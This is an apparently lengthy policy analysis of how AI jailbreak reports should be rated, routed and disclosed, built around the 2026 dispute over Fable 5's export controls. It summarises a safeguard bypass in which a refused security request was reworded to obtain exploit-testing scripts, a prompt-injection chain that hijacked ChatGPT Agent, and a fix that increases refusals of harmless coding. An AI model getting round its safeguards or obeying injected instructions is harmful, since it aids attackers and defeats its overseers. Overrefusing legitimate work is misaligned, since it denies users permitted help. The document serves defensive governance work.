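David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, gave the fullest public explanation. According to *US Export Controls on Anthropic AI* (2026), a report by the news agency ANI, he said that someone had found a jailbreak, that Anthropic had refused to fix it, and that the controls were meant to make the company do so. He urged Anthropic to cooperate so that the restrictions could end quickly. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that another senior official said the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the vulnerabilities had damaged the government's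 trust.

Officials also complained about the timing of the release, according to Axios reporting cited in The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*. An executive order of 2 June had called for the government to review new models through a clearinghouse, and Anthropic released Fable 5 before the government had set one up. The review was supposed to be voluntary, so releasing it early was at most a breach of good faith.

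The case for acting quickly was reasonable. Anthropic itself described the underlying model as very good at hacking, and the administration said the warning came from a "highly credible trusted partner". If the warning was right, each day spent analyzing it gave attackers another day with the model. Even Mowshowitz, who said the alleged jailbreak wasn't a jailbreak, thought Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down. In *The Once And Future Fable #3* he wrote that the White House needs the power to demand a takedown for a good reason, and should get some deference in an emergency.

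#### Anthropic's account

Anthropic published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* on the day of the order. Anthropic said that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and that it had received only "verbal evidence" of a narrow potential jailbreak. It had reviewed a report that it believed prompted the order, and said the vulnerabilities in the report were minor, already known, and could be found by other public models without any bypass. It also said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

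Anthropic also objected to the standard the government had applied. It argued that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all releases of advanced models, because every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to such jailbreaks. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

After two weeks of review with the government and Amazon, Anthropic published more evidence, which showed that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, among others, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, although five were its own.

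#### What the public evidence supports

Neither Amazon's report nor any government test of the bypass seems to be public. The best outside evidence comes from Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, who said she appeared to be the only independent expert to have read the report. In the account that Mowshowitz quotes, the researchers used open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted others. Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for security problems. The researchers then reworded the request, did several further steps by hand, and ended up with scripts for testing whether a repair worked.

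Moussouris concluded that this should never have led to export controls. She had taken a side by signing an open letter in which more than 100 security experts and executives asked the government to lift the controls. But her description of the experiment is specific and broadly consistent with Anthropic's.

The exploit demonstration is harder to classify than either side suggested. Anthropic described the work that the bypass allowed as routine and defensive, but the list it published after the redeployment of activities Fable 5 should block includes exploit development. A script that tests a repair can look much like one that attacks an unrepaired system. Officials therefore had some reason to say that the safeguards had failed, even if other models would have written the same script.

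Anthropic's comparison also covers only the examples in the Amazon report. If weaker models can solve the same easy problems, the examples show little about how Fable 5 would perform on a hard one with the bypass. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos. It also says researchers at CAISI, the government's AI testing unit, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. CAISI does not appear to have published that judgement. On the public evidence, Anthropic was probably right that the bypass was minor, but officials may have had information they didn't release.

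Anthropic says the new classifier, introduced as a fix, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. A provider that overrates a flaw can therefore make its model worse for honest users.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity draft

When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back, it pointed out that developers had no agreed standard for which jailbreaks to fix first, and governments had none for when to act. Anthropic then published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 for informational findings to CJS-4 for critical ones. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

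A grader scores the jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output matches expert work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
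| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

The sum of the scores determines a provisional level, but if capability gain is zero, the grader rates the jailbreak CJS-0 no matter how broad or easy it is. The grader can raise the provisional level but can't lower it. They might raise it because a single output is dangerous enough by itself, such as an unknown critical vulnerability in widely used software, or because the weakness will take a long time to fix. Secrecy lowers the discoverability score, so a jailbreak can become more severe if someone leaks it.

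Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a free logging component built into a huge number of programs. The flaw became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had made a model discover it that month, when Anthropic assumes no other tool or model could find it, the attacker would have gained something new and the jailbreak would be rated severe. If a jailbreak makes a model find the same flaw today, the capability gain is zero and the rating is CJS-0, because every scanner already detects it. Log4Shell's CVSS base score is still 10 out of 10, because CVSS rates what the flaw does to an unpatched server.

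If Anthropic's comparisons are right, the Amazon bypass offered little or no capability gain and would rate at or near CJS-0, but it would rate higher if it gave access to abilities that Anthropic had withheld, as officials feared. The scale would not have settled the argument, but it would have focused it on what an attacker could do with the bypass that widely available models couldn't already do, which both sides could test.

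The draft specifies a response only for jailbreaks at its top severity level. Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations for these as soon as it has confirmed the severity. The threshold is very high, since the draft's example is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. Anthropic has separately promised to notify the government of "significant jailbreaks", but it has not said which level on the scale counts as "significant".

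By early November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that compared flaws and incidents at NIST's May workshop, had released version 1.0 of a similar Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four scores, each from zero to three, for capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. Capability gain again limits how much the other scores count. A jailbreak gets three for scope if it works without redesign across at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack. A flaw that gets a zero may still be harmful, but ordinary policies and security ratings should deal with it. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

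### Objections to the scale

Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* portrays Anthropic as trying to write the rules for its whole industry. Anthropic has an obvious conflict of interest, because it had just lost a product for almost three weeks over a bypass and then proposed a scale on which that bypass would look minor. But the principle behind the scale predates the dispute, since NIST had already told providers in its draft misuse guidelines to compare a model with tools that attackers have. Techzine also agreed that the bypass was minor at most.

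A provider's discretion in applying the scale is a bigger problem than its role in writing the scale. Whoever chooses the comparison tools largely decides the capability gain, and therefore the rating. The rule against lowering a provisional level offers little protection if the provider also sets the scores that determine that level. The Forum's version involves more companies, but they have a similar interest in low ratings.

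The moving baseline causes a different difficulty. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, called the choice of baseline an open question in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). FAR.AI, the nonprofit that Gleave heads, has since shown how much may depend on that choice. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it reports that it ran the same attacks on four advanced models and found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks in the two weakest, covering cyberattacks and chemical, biological and other weapons, and none in the two strongest.

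If models with weak safeguards count as existing tools, a bypass of a well-protected model scores low whenever the poorly protected ones have similar abilities. The score fairly describes what an attacker gains, but it creates a poor incentive, because one company's neglect would make every other company's flaws look less urgent and all of them could put off repairs. A framework could require graders to record both the absolute danger of the output and the gain over existing tools. The gain would determine how urgent a repair is for an individual provider, and the absolute danger would show regulators when the whole industry has a problem. Each rating should also include a date and a list of the tools compared, so that someone can redo it later.

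The scale could underrate the three-provider bypass for a similar reason. Each provider might treat the other two models as tools that attackers already have, so all three might rate the capability gain at zero. Yet attackers would have the capability only because all three models share the same flaw. Graders should therefore measure the gain against what attackers could do if the bypass worked on no model.

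Neither scale has a score for how many providers a jailbreak affects. 0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for AI flaws, includes this in its own scale. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives the formula:

Score = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

BV is the share of tested vendors affected, and BM is the share of tested models affected. RT appears to stand for how well the technique works across subjects, and FD appears to stand for how dangerous the output is. With five vendors tested, a jailbreak gets 1.5 points for BV if it affects three vendors and 0.5 if it affects one. The formula's weakness is that it adds the scores, so a technique that works on every model and every subject gets 7 out of 10 even if its output is harmless. Anthropic's rule about zero capability gain avoids this, so a better scale might keep the rule and add a score for the number of providers affected.

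The CJS scale also covers only cyberattacks. Anthropic excludes other computer crime such as fraud, scams and theft from cryptocurrency wallets, though it blocks some of these activities by other means. 0DIN's scale is wider, and its *JEF Framework Expansion* announced seven more scoring attributes for harm categories the scale had lacked. Anthropic's axes could probably work for biological and chemical weapons, but capability gain would be much harder to measure because nobody can safely check whether a novice has learned to make a pathogen. For cyberattacks, a tester can check in minutes whether a scanner finds Log4Shell.

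Most of the axes don't apply to flaws that cause harm without an attacker, such as a chatbot inventing drug doses. For these, graders would need to ask how often the flaw occurs, how badly it could hurt someone, how many people rely on the answers, and whether they could notice the mistake. A government framework that covers every kind of flaw therefore needs a separate scale for accidental harm.

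### How CNAS would have government handle reports

CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) came out on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. It starts from the premise that no model will ever be free of jailbreaks. Anthropic reported in January that over 1,700 hours of testing and 198,000 attempts had produced no universal jailbreak of its defences, but testers still found narrower ones. In April the UK's AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. A government that treated every jailbreak as an emergency would be responding to emergencies constantly, so CNAS wants the response to depend on the degree of risk.

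CNAS recommends that CAISI and the NSA meet model providers every month to assess whether attackers or defenders are ahead. The two agencies would also run a permanent process for jailbreak reports. Their staff would reproduce each attack and its variants, test it on other companies' models, rate its severity, share the result within government, and authorise public disclosure in a way that limits the risk. They would judge severity by four things:

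- Universality: whether the jailbreak works for one prompt, across one subject, or across several.
- Depth: whether it works for a single reply, a longer conversation, or an extended task that the model carries out by itself.
- Unlocks: how dangerous the resulting content is, compared with what people can already get.
- Diffusion: how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique.

Three of these resemble Anthropic's breadth, capability gain and discoverability. Depth is the useful addition, because an attacker can do much more with a model that keeps cooperating through a long task than with one forbidden answer. Depth can also change quickly. According to CNAS, AISI developed a jailbreak of Fable 5 for single replies within hours and extended it to longer autonomous work within days. CNAS's universality criterion also covers different subjects, so it applies beyond cyberattacks.

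The response would grow with the risk, from patching the jailbreak, through broader changes to the safeguards and identity checks on users, to cutting off public access. The government could also help likely targets strengthen their defences, which no provider can do alone. CNAS doesn't specify which severity justifies which response, so officials could still have shut down Fable 5 under its plan, but they would have had their own test results first. By testing variants of the Amazon bypass, CAISI could have found out what the technique could do on harder problems, which Anthropic's comparison didn't establish.

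### Who should grade, and how appeals could work

Neither Anthropic's draft nor the CNAS proposal includes a way to appeal a rating, and the draft does not say who would assign ratings. A framework could give the job to the provider, an independent panel or a government tester.

| Grader | Main strengths | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Has the model, its logs and a version without safeguards, and can start at once | A high rating may cost it money or a product |
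| Independent panel | Has no product to protect and no power to enforce | Needs funding, access to models and secure handling, and may be slow |
| Government tester | Can test several companies' models and use secret information about threats | May face political pressure, and belongs to the government that imposes restrictions |

Gleave's disputes with companies over severity suggest that providers' conflict of interest is real. Many people will also doubt the government's motives, even if its testers do careful work, because the Defense Department declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in February 2026, months before the Fable 5 order. A federal judge strongly criticised that decision in March. FAR.AI's comparison shows that outsiders can test several models on equal terms, but FAR.AI also works for some of the developers, so a panel would need rules on conflicts of interest.

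Dividing the work among the three seems better than choosing one. The provider could give each report a provisional rating within a few days and list the tools it compared. CAISI could check every rating near or above the threshold for notifying the government, plus a random sample of lower ones, because a provider that wants to avoid attention will underrate its flaws. A panel could then hear appeals. Cattell and colleagues proposed a similar panel for rejected flaw reports, but this one would also decide how serious a flaw is.

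Providers would appeal ratings they think are too high, and reporters would appeal those they think are too low. A reporter should be able to send the panel the evidence already submitted, without having to prove misuse. The panel could ask the provider for logs and test results that the reporter can't see. Until the panel decides, the provider should handle the flaw as if the higher rating were correct.

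A provider facing a restriction needs stronger rights, because a shutdown can do great damage before anyone decides the appeal. The government should give written reasons and let provider staff with security clearance examine the evidence. Anthropic says it got neither at the outset. In an emergency, officials may have to act first, but the restriction could lapse after, say, seven days unless CAISI has reproduced the bypass and confirmed a rating above the threshold. The Fable 5 controls lasted 18 days. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein told Understanding AI that the government's legal position was "facially plausible", so going to court may not be a good substitute for this kind of appeal.

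The panel should also exclude anyone employed by a competitor of the provider under review, because competitors may gain customers when a rival's model goes offline. The panel could still take evidence from competitors, who often have the best technical knowledge.

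## Getting one report to every affected provider and to government

A severity rating helps one provider decide how urgently to repair a flaw, but other providers whose models have the same flaw may never hear of it. Suppose the researcher with the three-provider bypass writes to only one company. Its staff would have to spend time testing competitors' models to learn who else has the flaw. Warning those competitors would help them while revealing a weakness in the company's own product. The company would get almost nothing in return unless the competitors later warned it about flaws in the same way.

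The public has much more to gain. If the three models have similar abilities, an attacker needs only one that still has the flaw, so the first company's repair does little good until the other two fix theirs. If each company decides for itself, competitors will therefore warn each other less often than they should. A framework can make it easier for finders to contact every affected provider, give the job to a coordinator, or do both.

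### FLARE-AI's routing tool

Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI so that one submission could reach many recipients. A reporter goes through four main stages:

1. She answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If she answers yes to the third, the form directs her to the proper authorities and accepts nothing further.
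2. The first two answers determine which questions appear beyond the six required fields. When she selects the affected products, it shows her the policies that the flaw may violate.
3. The software produces a report in JSON-LD, a format that labels each piece of information so that other programs can interpret it. She can download the report and stop there. By default FLARE-AI keeps no copy and doesn't ask who she is.
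4. If she wants to send the report, she chooses from dozens of AI developers, agencies, coordinators and flaw databases. The software suggests recipients and automatically lists the developer of any model she has tagged. It delivers the report through programming interfaces and official email addresses.

For the three-provider bypass, the researcher would answer no, yes and no, tag three models and send one report instead of three. This saves her a lot of work, but she still has to find out which models have the flaw, because FLARE-AI doesn't test them. A fourth provider whose model she never tried wouldn't get the report unless she guessed that its model was affected and added it.

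Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that people could abuse easy distribution without proper access controls. Some possible recipients also run public databases, so a reporter with a dangerous bypass should send the working prompts only to the providers and a coordinator, and give the databases a general description. It would be safer if the form did this by default.

Nobody has yet measured FLARE-AI's effect on reporting, triage or coordination. Security researchers who tried early versions found unclear terms and missing "unknown" options. The designers fixed these problems, but this shows only that the form became easier to complete. Several organisations have committed to connecting their systems to it. Staff from Google, Hugging Face and CERT co-wrote the paper, which should help with adoption but is also a reason for an independent evaluation. A government could fund a trial in which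 some reporters use FLARE-AI and others use the existing forms, then count how many affected providers receive a usable report.

The tool also doesn't format reports for regulators. Longpre and colleagues describe it as a way to coordinate, not to comply with reporting laws, though developers could extend the format.

### Four candidate coordinators

A coordinator can test other models, follow up with companies that don't reply and settle on a common publication date, none of which a form can do. CERT/CC, which coordinated disclosure of the two 2025 jailbreaks, has the most relevant experience. It uses a web platform called the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE). According to Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*, anyone can submit a report to VINCE anonymously, or leave contact details and join the discussion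 with vendors.

CISA uses the same platform for its own disclosure programme. According to its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, CISA aims to publish at the same time as the vendors and the reporter. That suits a bypass that affects several companies, because one that publishes early exposes the others. But the companies also need to learn of the flaw at about the same time. In one 2025 case, X learned of the flaw 33 days after the first five companies did.

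CERT/CC's main problem is likely to be capacity. Jerry Gamblin of Cisco forecasts that the CVE catalogue will gain about 70,000 records in 2026, 46% more than in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Jailbreak reports would take analysts' time away from those software flaws, and each report takes longer to check because the analyst has to run many prompts on several models.

The Frontier Model Forum has arranged an information-sharing agreement among its member companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. This could be the fastest way to share a report, since the members already know one another and have agreed on terms. However, the agreement does not cover companies outside the Forum, and an attacker can target any of them instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the members to use the agreement heavily and to publish how much they use it. Without such figures, outsiders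 can't tell how often the companies share working jailbreaks.

The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), led by the Department of Homeland Security. Members of similar centres for banks, hospitals and other sectors already warn one another about attacks. The AI centre would share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. This seems most useful to organisations that use AI. A hospital could disconnect an assistant from its email after a warning about prompt injection, but it could do nothing about a bypass that makes a public chatbot explain how to build a weapon. The plan describes the centre only briefly, so the centre could still handle both kinds of flaw.

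Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks. It would accept reports all year, grade them on a scale that all the main developers helped write, and ask outside specialists to check dangerous outputs. It would then notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. It could also hold shared data for training classifiers, so that one company's fix helped the others. After the embargo, it would help the finder publish, pay a bounty from money the developers contributed, and release figures on how long each model's fixes took.

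This proposal fits the three-provider bypass best, because routing, grading and repair would all happen in one place. One weakness is that the clearinghouse would check reporters' identities, which makes sense for people who handle weapons-related material but would deter anyone who needs to stay anonymous. Another is that developers would fund the bounties, so a company that disliked its ratings could threaten to stop paying. Fixing contributions several years in advance would reduce that pressure.

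### Gold Eagle

Gold Eagle, the voluntary federal clearinghouse, already does some of this work for a different kind of flaw, software vulnerabilities found with AI. President Trump ordered its creation on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days to form it, in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. The clearinghouse checks reports, coordinates repairs, and coordinates the search for vulnerabilities so that AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure don't duplicate work.

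The White House (2026) launched Gold Eagle in July and announced that it had begun taking in vulnerabilities. The program responds to the problem that models such as Claude Mythos can find software flaws faster than many maintainers can repair them. SC Media reports that Anthropic is likely to participate, and that Gold Eagle mainly coordinates and does not order companies to fix anything.

#### Whether it accepts flaws in AI models

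Going by the public evidence, Gold Eagle does not cover flaws in AI models themselves. The order mentions only software vulnerabilities. Mondaq quotes CISA guidance that describes Gold Eagle as a system for "AI-enabled vulnerability reporting", which refers to flaws found with the help of AI, not flaws in AI models. An ordinary bug in the software around a model, such as one that shows a customer someone else's chats, should still qualify.

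Like the CVE program's rules, the federal definition of a security vulnerability probably covers a prompt injection that leaks email but not a jailbreak that yields weapon instructions. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* explains that federal law defines a security vulnerability as any attribute of hardware, software, process or procedure that could help defeat a security control. The law defines a security control as protection for the confidentiality, integrity and availability of an information system or its information, which probably excludes a chatbot's safeguards against giving harmful answers.

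A jailbreak report could still pass through Gold Eagle on its way to CERT/CC, because the two share the VINCE platform. Steptoe describes reports entering VINCE and going to Gold Eagle for triage, whereas GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* quotes CISA describing Gold Eagle as an additional source of reports for VINCE. Either way, researchers should address jailbreak reports to CERT/CC, because it is the one of the two with experience of jailbreaks. CISA could remove the doubt by publishing a sentence on whether Gold Eagle accepts reports of model flaws.

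#### Doubts and replies

Cybersecurity Dive interviewed several security experts a month after the launch. Most of their doubts would also apply to a clearinghouse for AI flaws.

Katie Moussouris, the security executive who read Amazon's report on Claude Fable 5, pointed out that "deconfliction only works on the people inside the tent". Researchers outside the programme will keep searching where they like and reporting to vendors directly. She also said CERT/CC had too few funded analysts for a programme of this size, so reports could wait for weeks or months. The Software Engineering Institute, which runs CERT/CC, replied in part that VINCE will use automation and AI to analyse and rank reports before they reach its analysts. This should help with duplicates, but the analysts will still have to contact and negotiate with vendors.

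Another objection is that Treasury has the wrong background. Moussouris said coordination depends on trust, which researchers and vendors have built with CERT/CC over decades but have never had with Treasury. The administration had some reason to choose Treasury, because large banks were among the first users of Mythos. Alex Stamos, security chief at the software company Corridor, would prefer to restaff CISA, to which Congress had assigned the job. He also thinks a government clearinghouse is unnecessary because private companies are already doing this work well.

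Stamos may be right about ordinary software. IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation, and the security company Chainguard have each launched a coordination project in recent months. His argument is much weaker for flaws in AI models. The main private arrangement for those is the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, and outsiders cannot see how well it works.

Some of the experts also saw benefits. Dan Lorenc, head of Chainguard, thought the government could help by telling people about a vulnerability and what to do about it. Moussouris agreed that a clearinghouse could be valuable if it confirmed findings, removed duplicates and sent fixes to everyone affected. She urged the government to record a baseline now so that it could later show whether Gold Eagle had helped. CISA says Gold Eagle supplements rather than replaces private efforts.

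#### Legal protection for companies that share

Companies were also unsure what they risked by taking part. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), a law firm alert from late July, noted that the administration had not explained how it would keep submissions confidential or whether regulators could use them. In Pape's *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (2026), a lawyer warned that a bank could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits by submitting vulnerabilities.

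According to Mondaq, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from liability when they share cyber threat information and defensive measures, gives them antitrust protection for working together, and limits how regulators can use what they share. A senior official told reporters that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without the law (The Record, *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*).

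However, Congress has extended the Act only to 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035, but the Senate had not begun to debate its own version by early November.

A longer extension of the Act would not be enough for AI flaws. If a safeguard bypass that yields weapon instructions is not a security vulnerability under federal law, the Act may not protect a company that sends it to a competitor. Congress could fix this by adding such bypasses to the information that companies may share under the Act.

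### Governments as finders

Governments also find flaws themselves. In 2025 CAISI found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer and use websites for its user. According to OpenAI, each seemed of little use alone because of other protections, but CAISI combined them with a prompt injection that hijacked the agent. Under certain conditions, this could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of receiving the report.

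That is much less time than CERT/CC allowed for the 2025 jailbreaks, but the cases aren't very similar. CAISI reported a specific software fault to one company it already worked with. A bypass that depends on how a model was trained usually takes longer to fix, even if the provider can quickly block its exact wording.

The UK's AISI tested the protections against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on ways around them. OpenAI gave AISI's testers access that outsiders would not get, including unreleased versions of the safeguards and models with some protections removed. With that access, testers can identify which layer of a defence failed, which makes their reports much more useful to the engineers who repair it.

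Executive Order 14409 could give US agencies more of this access. It gave them 60 days to design a voluntary arrangement for models with advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, based on classified tests. A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* notes that industry representatives had argued that a longer timeline would slow product releases.

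Thirty days should be enough to find obvious weaknesses, since AISI has found jailbreaks of advanced models within hours. But these terms concern what a model can do in cyberattacks more than how well its safeguards work. Agencies may share their capability assessments with developers where appropriate, but the order doesn't require them to report flaws to the developer or warn other companies.

Government testers are well placed to find out whether a flaw in one company's model also affects others, because they have agreements with several competitors and no product to sell. When CAISI confirms a bypass in one model, it could try the same technique on the other companies' models. The agreements would have to permit this, and CAISI could tell each company only about its own model.

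### When a government might keep a flaw secret

A government that learns of a flaw may want to use it. With the ChatGPT Agent vulnerabilities, for example, an intelligence service might take over a foreign official's agent and read that person's email. To do so, it would have to leave the flaw unfixed for every other user, including its own citizens.

For ordinary software, the US government decides such cases through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Under a charter the White House published in 2017, an agency that finds a vulnerability unknown to the public submits it to a board of representatives from intelligence, law enforcement and civilian agencies. They compare the danger of leaving systems exposed with the value of the flaw for spying, investigations or military operations. The government then either tells the vendor or keeps the flaw secret for a time and reviews the decision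 later. The charter favours disclosure unless there is an overriding reason against it, but it lets confidentiality agreements with private partners restrict what the government discloses.

This process was not written for AI models, and Executive Order 14409 does not mention it. It should apply to a flaw that lets an attacker control an agent's computer, since that is a conventional security vulnerability. It is less clear whether it should apply to a jailbreak. The government would usually gain little by keeping a jailbreak secret, because it can ask a domestic developer for a model without the safeguards. It might gain more by keeping quiet about a bypass in a foreign company's model, or a prompt injection that works on many agents at once.

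The NSA's combination of roles makes the conflict worse. The agency gathers foreign intelligence, runs the secretariat for the equities process, helps to shape Gold Eagle, and decides which models enter pre-release testing. A provider asked to report every serious flaw to the government may reasonably want to know whether the NSA will see the report before a fix is ready.

The conflict is greatest when the government knows of a flaw and the provider doesn't. A flaw that a provider or an outside researcher reports to a coordinator is less of a problem if the affected companies hear no later than the government. A framework could therefore require the coordinator to notify those companies before the government or at the same time, and prohibit agencies from delaying that notice. It could also forbid agencies to use reports for anything except defence, but this would be hard to check from outside,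 so the timing rule probably matters more. For flaws that government testers find, the simplest safeguard is a standing commitment to tell the developer, rather than deciding case by case whether to keep a flaw secret.

### Who should run the coordinator

A government can run the coordinator itself, pay an independent body to do it, or leave it to industry. Gold Eagle, CERT/CC and the Frontier Model Forum are the closest existing examples.

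| | Government-run | Government-funded | Industry-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Finders and foreign companies may fear intelligence or enforcement use | Stronger, if it has no enforcement or intelligence role | Good among members, weaker for outside finders |
| Speed | Can get companies' attention quickly, but may need several agencies to agree | Depends on how many analysts it can pay | Fast between members, with no guarantee for others |
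| Liability | Regulators may see what a company admits, unless a law limits its use | Lower, if the law protects reports from regulators and lawsuits | Rests on contracts, which do not stop lawsuits by outsiders |
| Antitrust | Low, though companies still need limits on what they discuss | Low, because companies need not deal with one another directly | Highest, because competitors exchange information themselves |
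| Central store | An obvious target, which government agencies may also want to use | Also a target | Also a target, and members may learn about competitors' weaknesses |

Antitrust law seems the most manageable of these problems. Sharing a jailbreak so that competitors can defend against it doesn't raise prices or limit what customers can buy. The risk would be greater if companies used the same meetings to agree on when to release models or which researchers to ban. A coordinator can limit the discussions to technical facts and keep a written record of them.

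A central store is a more serious danger. Moussouris warned that a collection of unpatched software flaws would let attackers break into one place instead of more than a thousand. Recent breaches show that government agencies are not especially safe places to keep such a collection. FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* reports that an intruder got into systems at the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, and that the CIA and FBI were also breached recently. Neither Gold Eagle nor VINCE appears to have been involved. Officials told The Record at the launch that they were still building a way to distribute vulnerabilities without leaks.

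FLARE-AI avoids the problem by keeping no reports, but a coordinator that tests models needs the working prompts for at least a few days. It could store them separately from the list of affected companies, so that an intruder who got one would not automatically have the other. Once every provider had received the prompts and fixed the flaw, the coordinator could delete its copy and keep only a general description.

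A government-funded body seems the best choice for AI flaws, mainly because it can deal with everyone. DeepSeek replied to CERT/CC in 2025, even if only to dispute the classification, and a Chinese company would be less likely to answer an office where the NSA had a role. The Forum's members could keep warning one another directly, which would often be faster. CERT/CC is the obvious place to start, but it would need more analysts and people who know how to test models, or a new duty to report would only lengthen its queue.

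The coordinator should do the transfer testing itself. When a provider confirms a serious bypass and reports it, the coordinator's staff could try it on every major model, using ordinary accounts or, for models with published weights, their own computers. Only providers whose models failed would receive the prompts, so fewer companies would hold the technique. The finder would not have to do the testing, and the first provider would have one place to send its warning. But the staff would be breaking the same terms of service as the finder, so the required safe harbour has to cover them too.

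## How long a flaw stays secret and what is published

After a coordinator has warned every affected provider, someone must decide when to tell the public and how much to reveal. Publishing a flaw lets users protect themselves and gives the provider a reason to fix it quickly. It also tells attackers that the flaw exists, and sometimes how to use it. Researchers measured both effects for ordinary software in the early 2000s. Nobody seems to have published similar measurements for AI, or even figures on how long providers take to fix reported flaws.

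### Whether publication speeds up repairs

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, used records from CERT/CC and the security website SecurityFocus to test whether disclosure makes vendors patch faster. They estimated that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, and that immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors responded faster to flaws that CERT/CC handled, perhaps because CERT/CC had better contacts with them and provided useful analysis. A good coordinator may therefore speed up repairs even before it publishes a flaw.

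A later reanalysis makes the effect of publication less certain. The Shape of Code blog post *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) used data from 2001 to 2003 released by the same researchers and found that public flaws went unpatched for longer than privately reported ones. One possible reason is that people report the most dangerous flaws privately and vendors fix those first. After adjusting for severity and other factors, the blogger concluded that patches for privately reported flaws took about 35% longer than patches for public ones.

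This conclusion appears to be backwards. The blogger used a Cox model, which estimates how likely a patch is to arrive at any given moment, so a figure 35% higher should mean a shorter wait, not a longer one. The model also fitted the data poorly. The reanalysis doesn't confirm that publication speeds up patches, and may even suggest the opposite.

### How publication helps attackers

In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (2006), Arora, Nandkumar and Telang compared attacks on secret flaws, public flaws without a patch, and patched flaws. They recorded traffic to 14 honeypots, which are computers set up only to record attacks, during nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003. They then matched this traffic to the known signatures of attacks on 328 randomly chosen vulnerabilities.

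They estimated the changes by comparing average attacks before and after each change, and by running a regression that allowed for fixed differences between vulnerabilities.

| Change in the flaw's status | Attacks per computer per day, comparison of averages | Attacks per computer per day, regression |
|---|---|---|
| Secret to public, no patch | +0.74 | +0.11 |
| Public to patched | −0.48 | +0.17 |
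| Secret to public and patched at once | +0.25 | +0.28 |

Both methods show more attacks after publication, but one estimate is almost seven times the other. The two methods also give conflicting results on whether patching a public flaw reduces attacks. A third method, which adjusted for the time since publication, suggested that a patch prevents about 31 attacks per computer per day. That is hard to believe because the average flaw drew fewer than one. Only 44 of the 328 flaws drew any attacks during the study, so a few heavily attacked flaws could have shifted the results considerably.

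Patches also seem to help attackers, who can study what the vendor changed. When a vendor published a flaw together with a patch, the first attack came after 16 days on average, compared with 40 days for a flaw published without one. Attackers can use what they learn because many customers are slow to install patches. A hosted AI model is safer in this respect, since the provider updates it for everyone at once and attackers can't inspect the new version.

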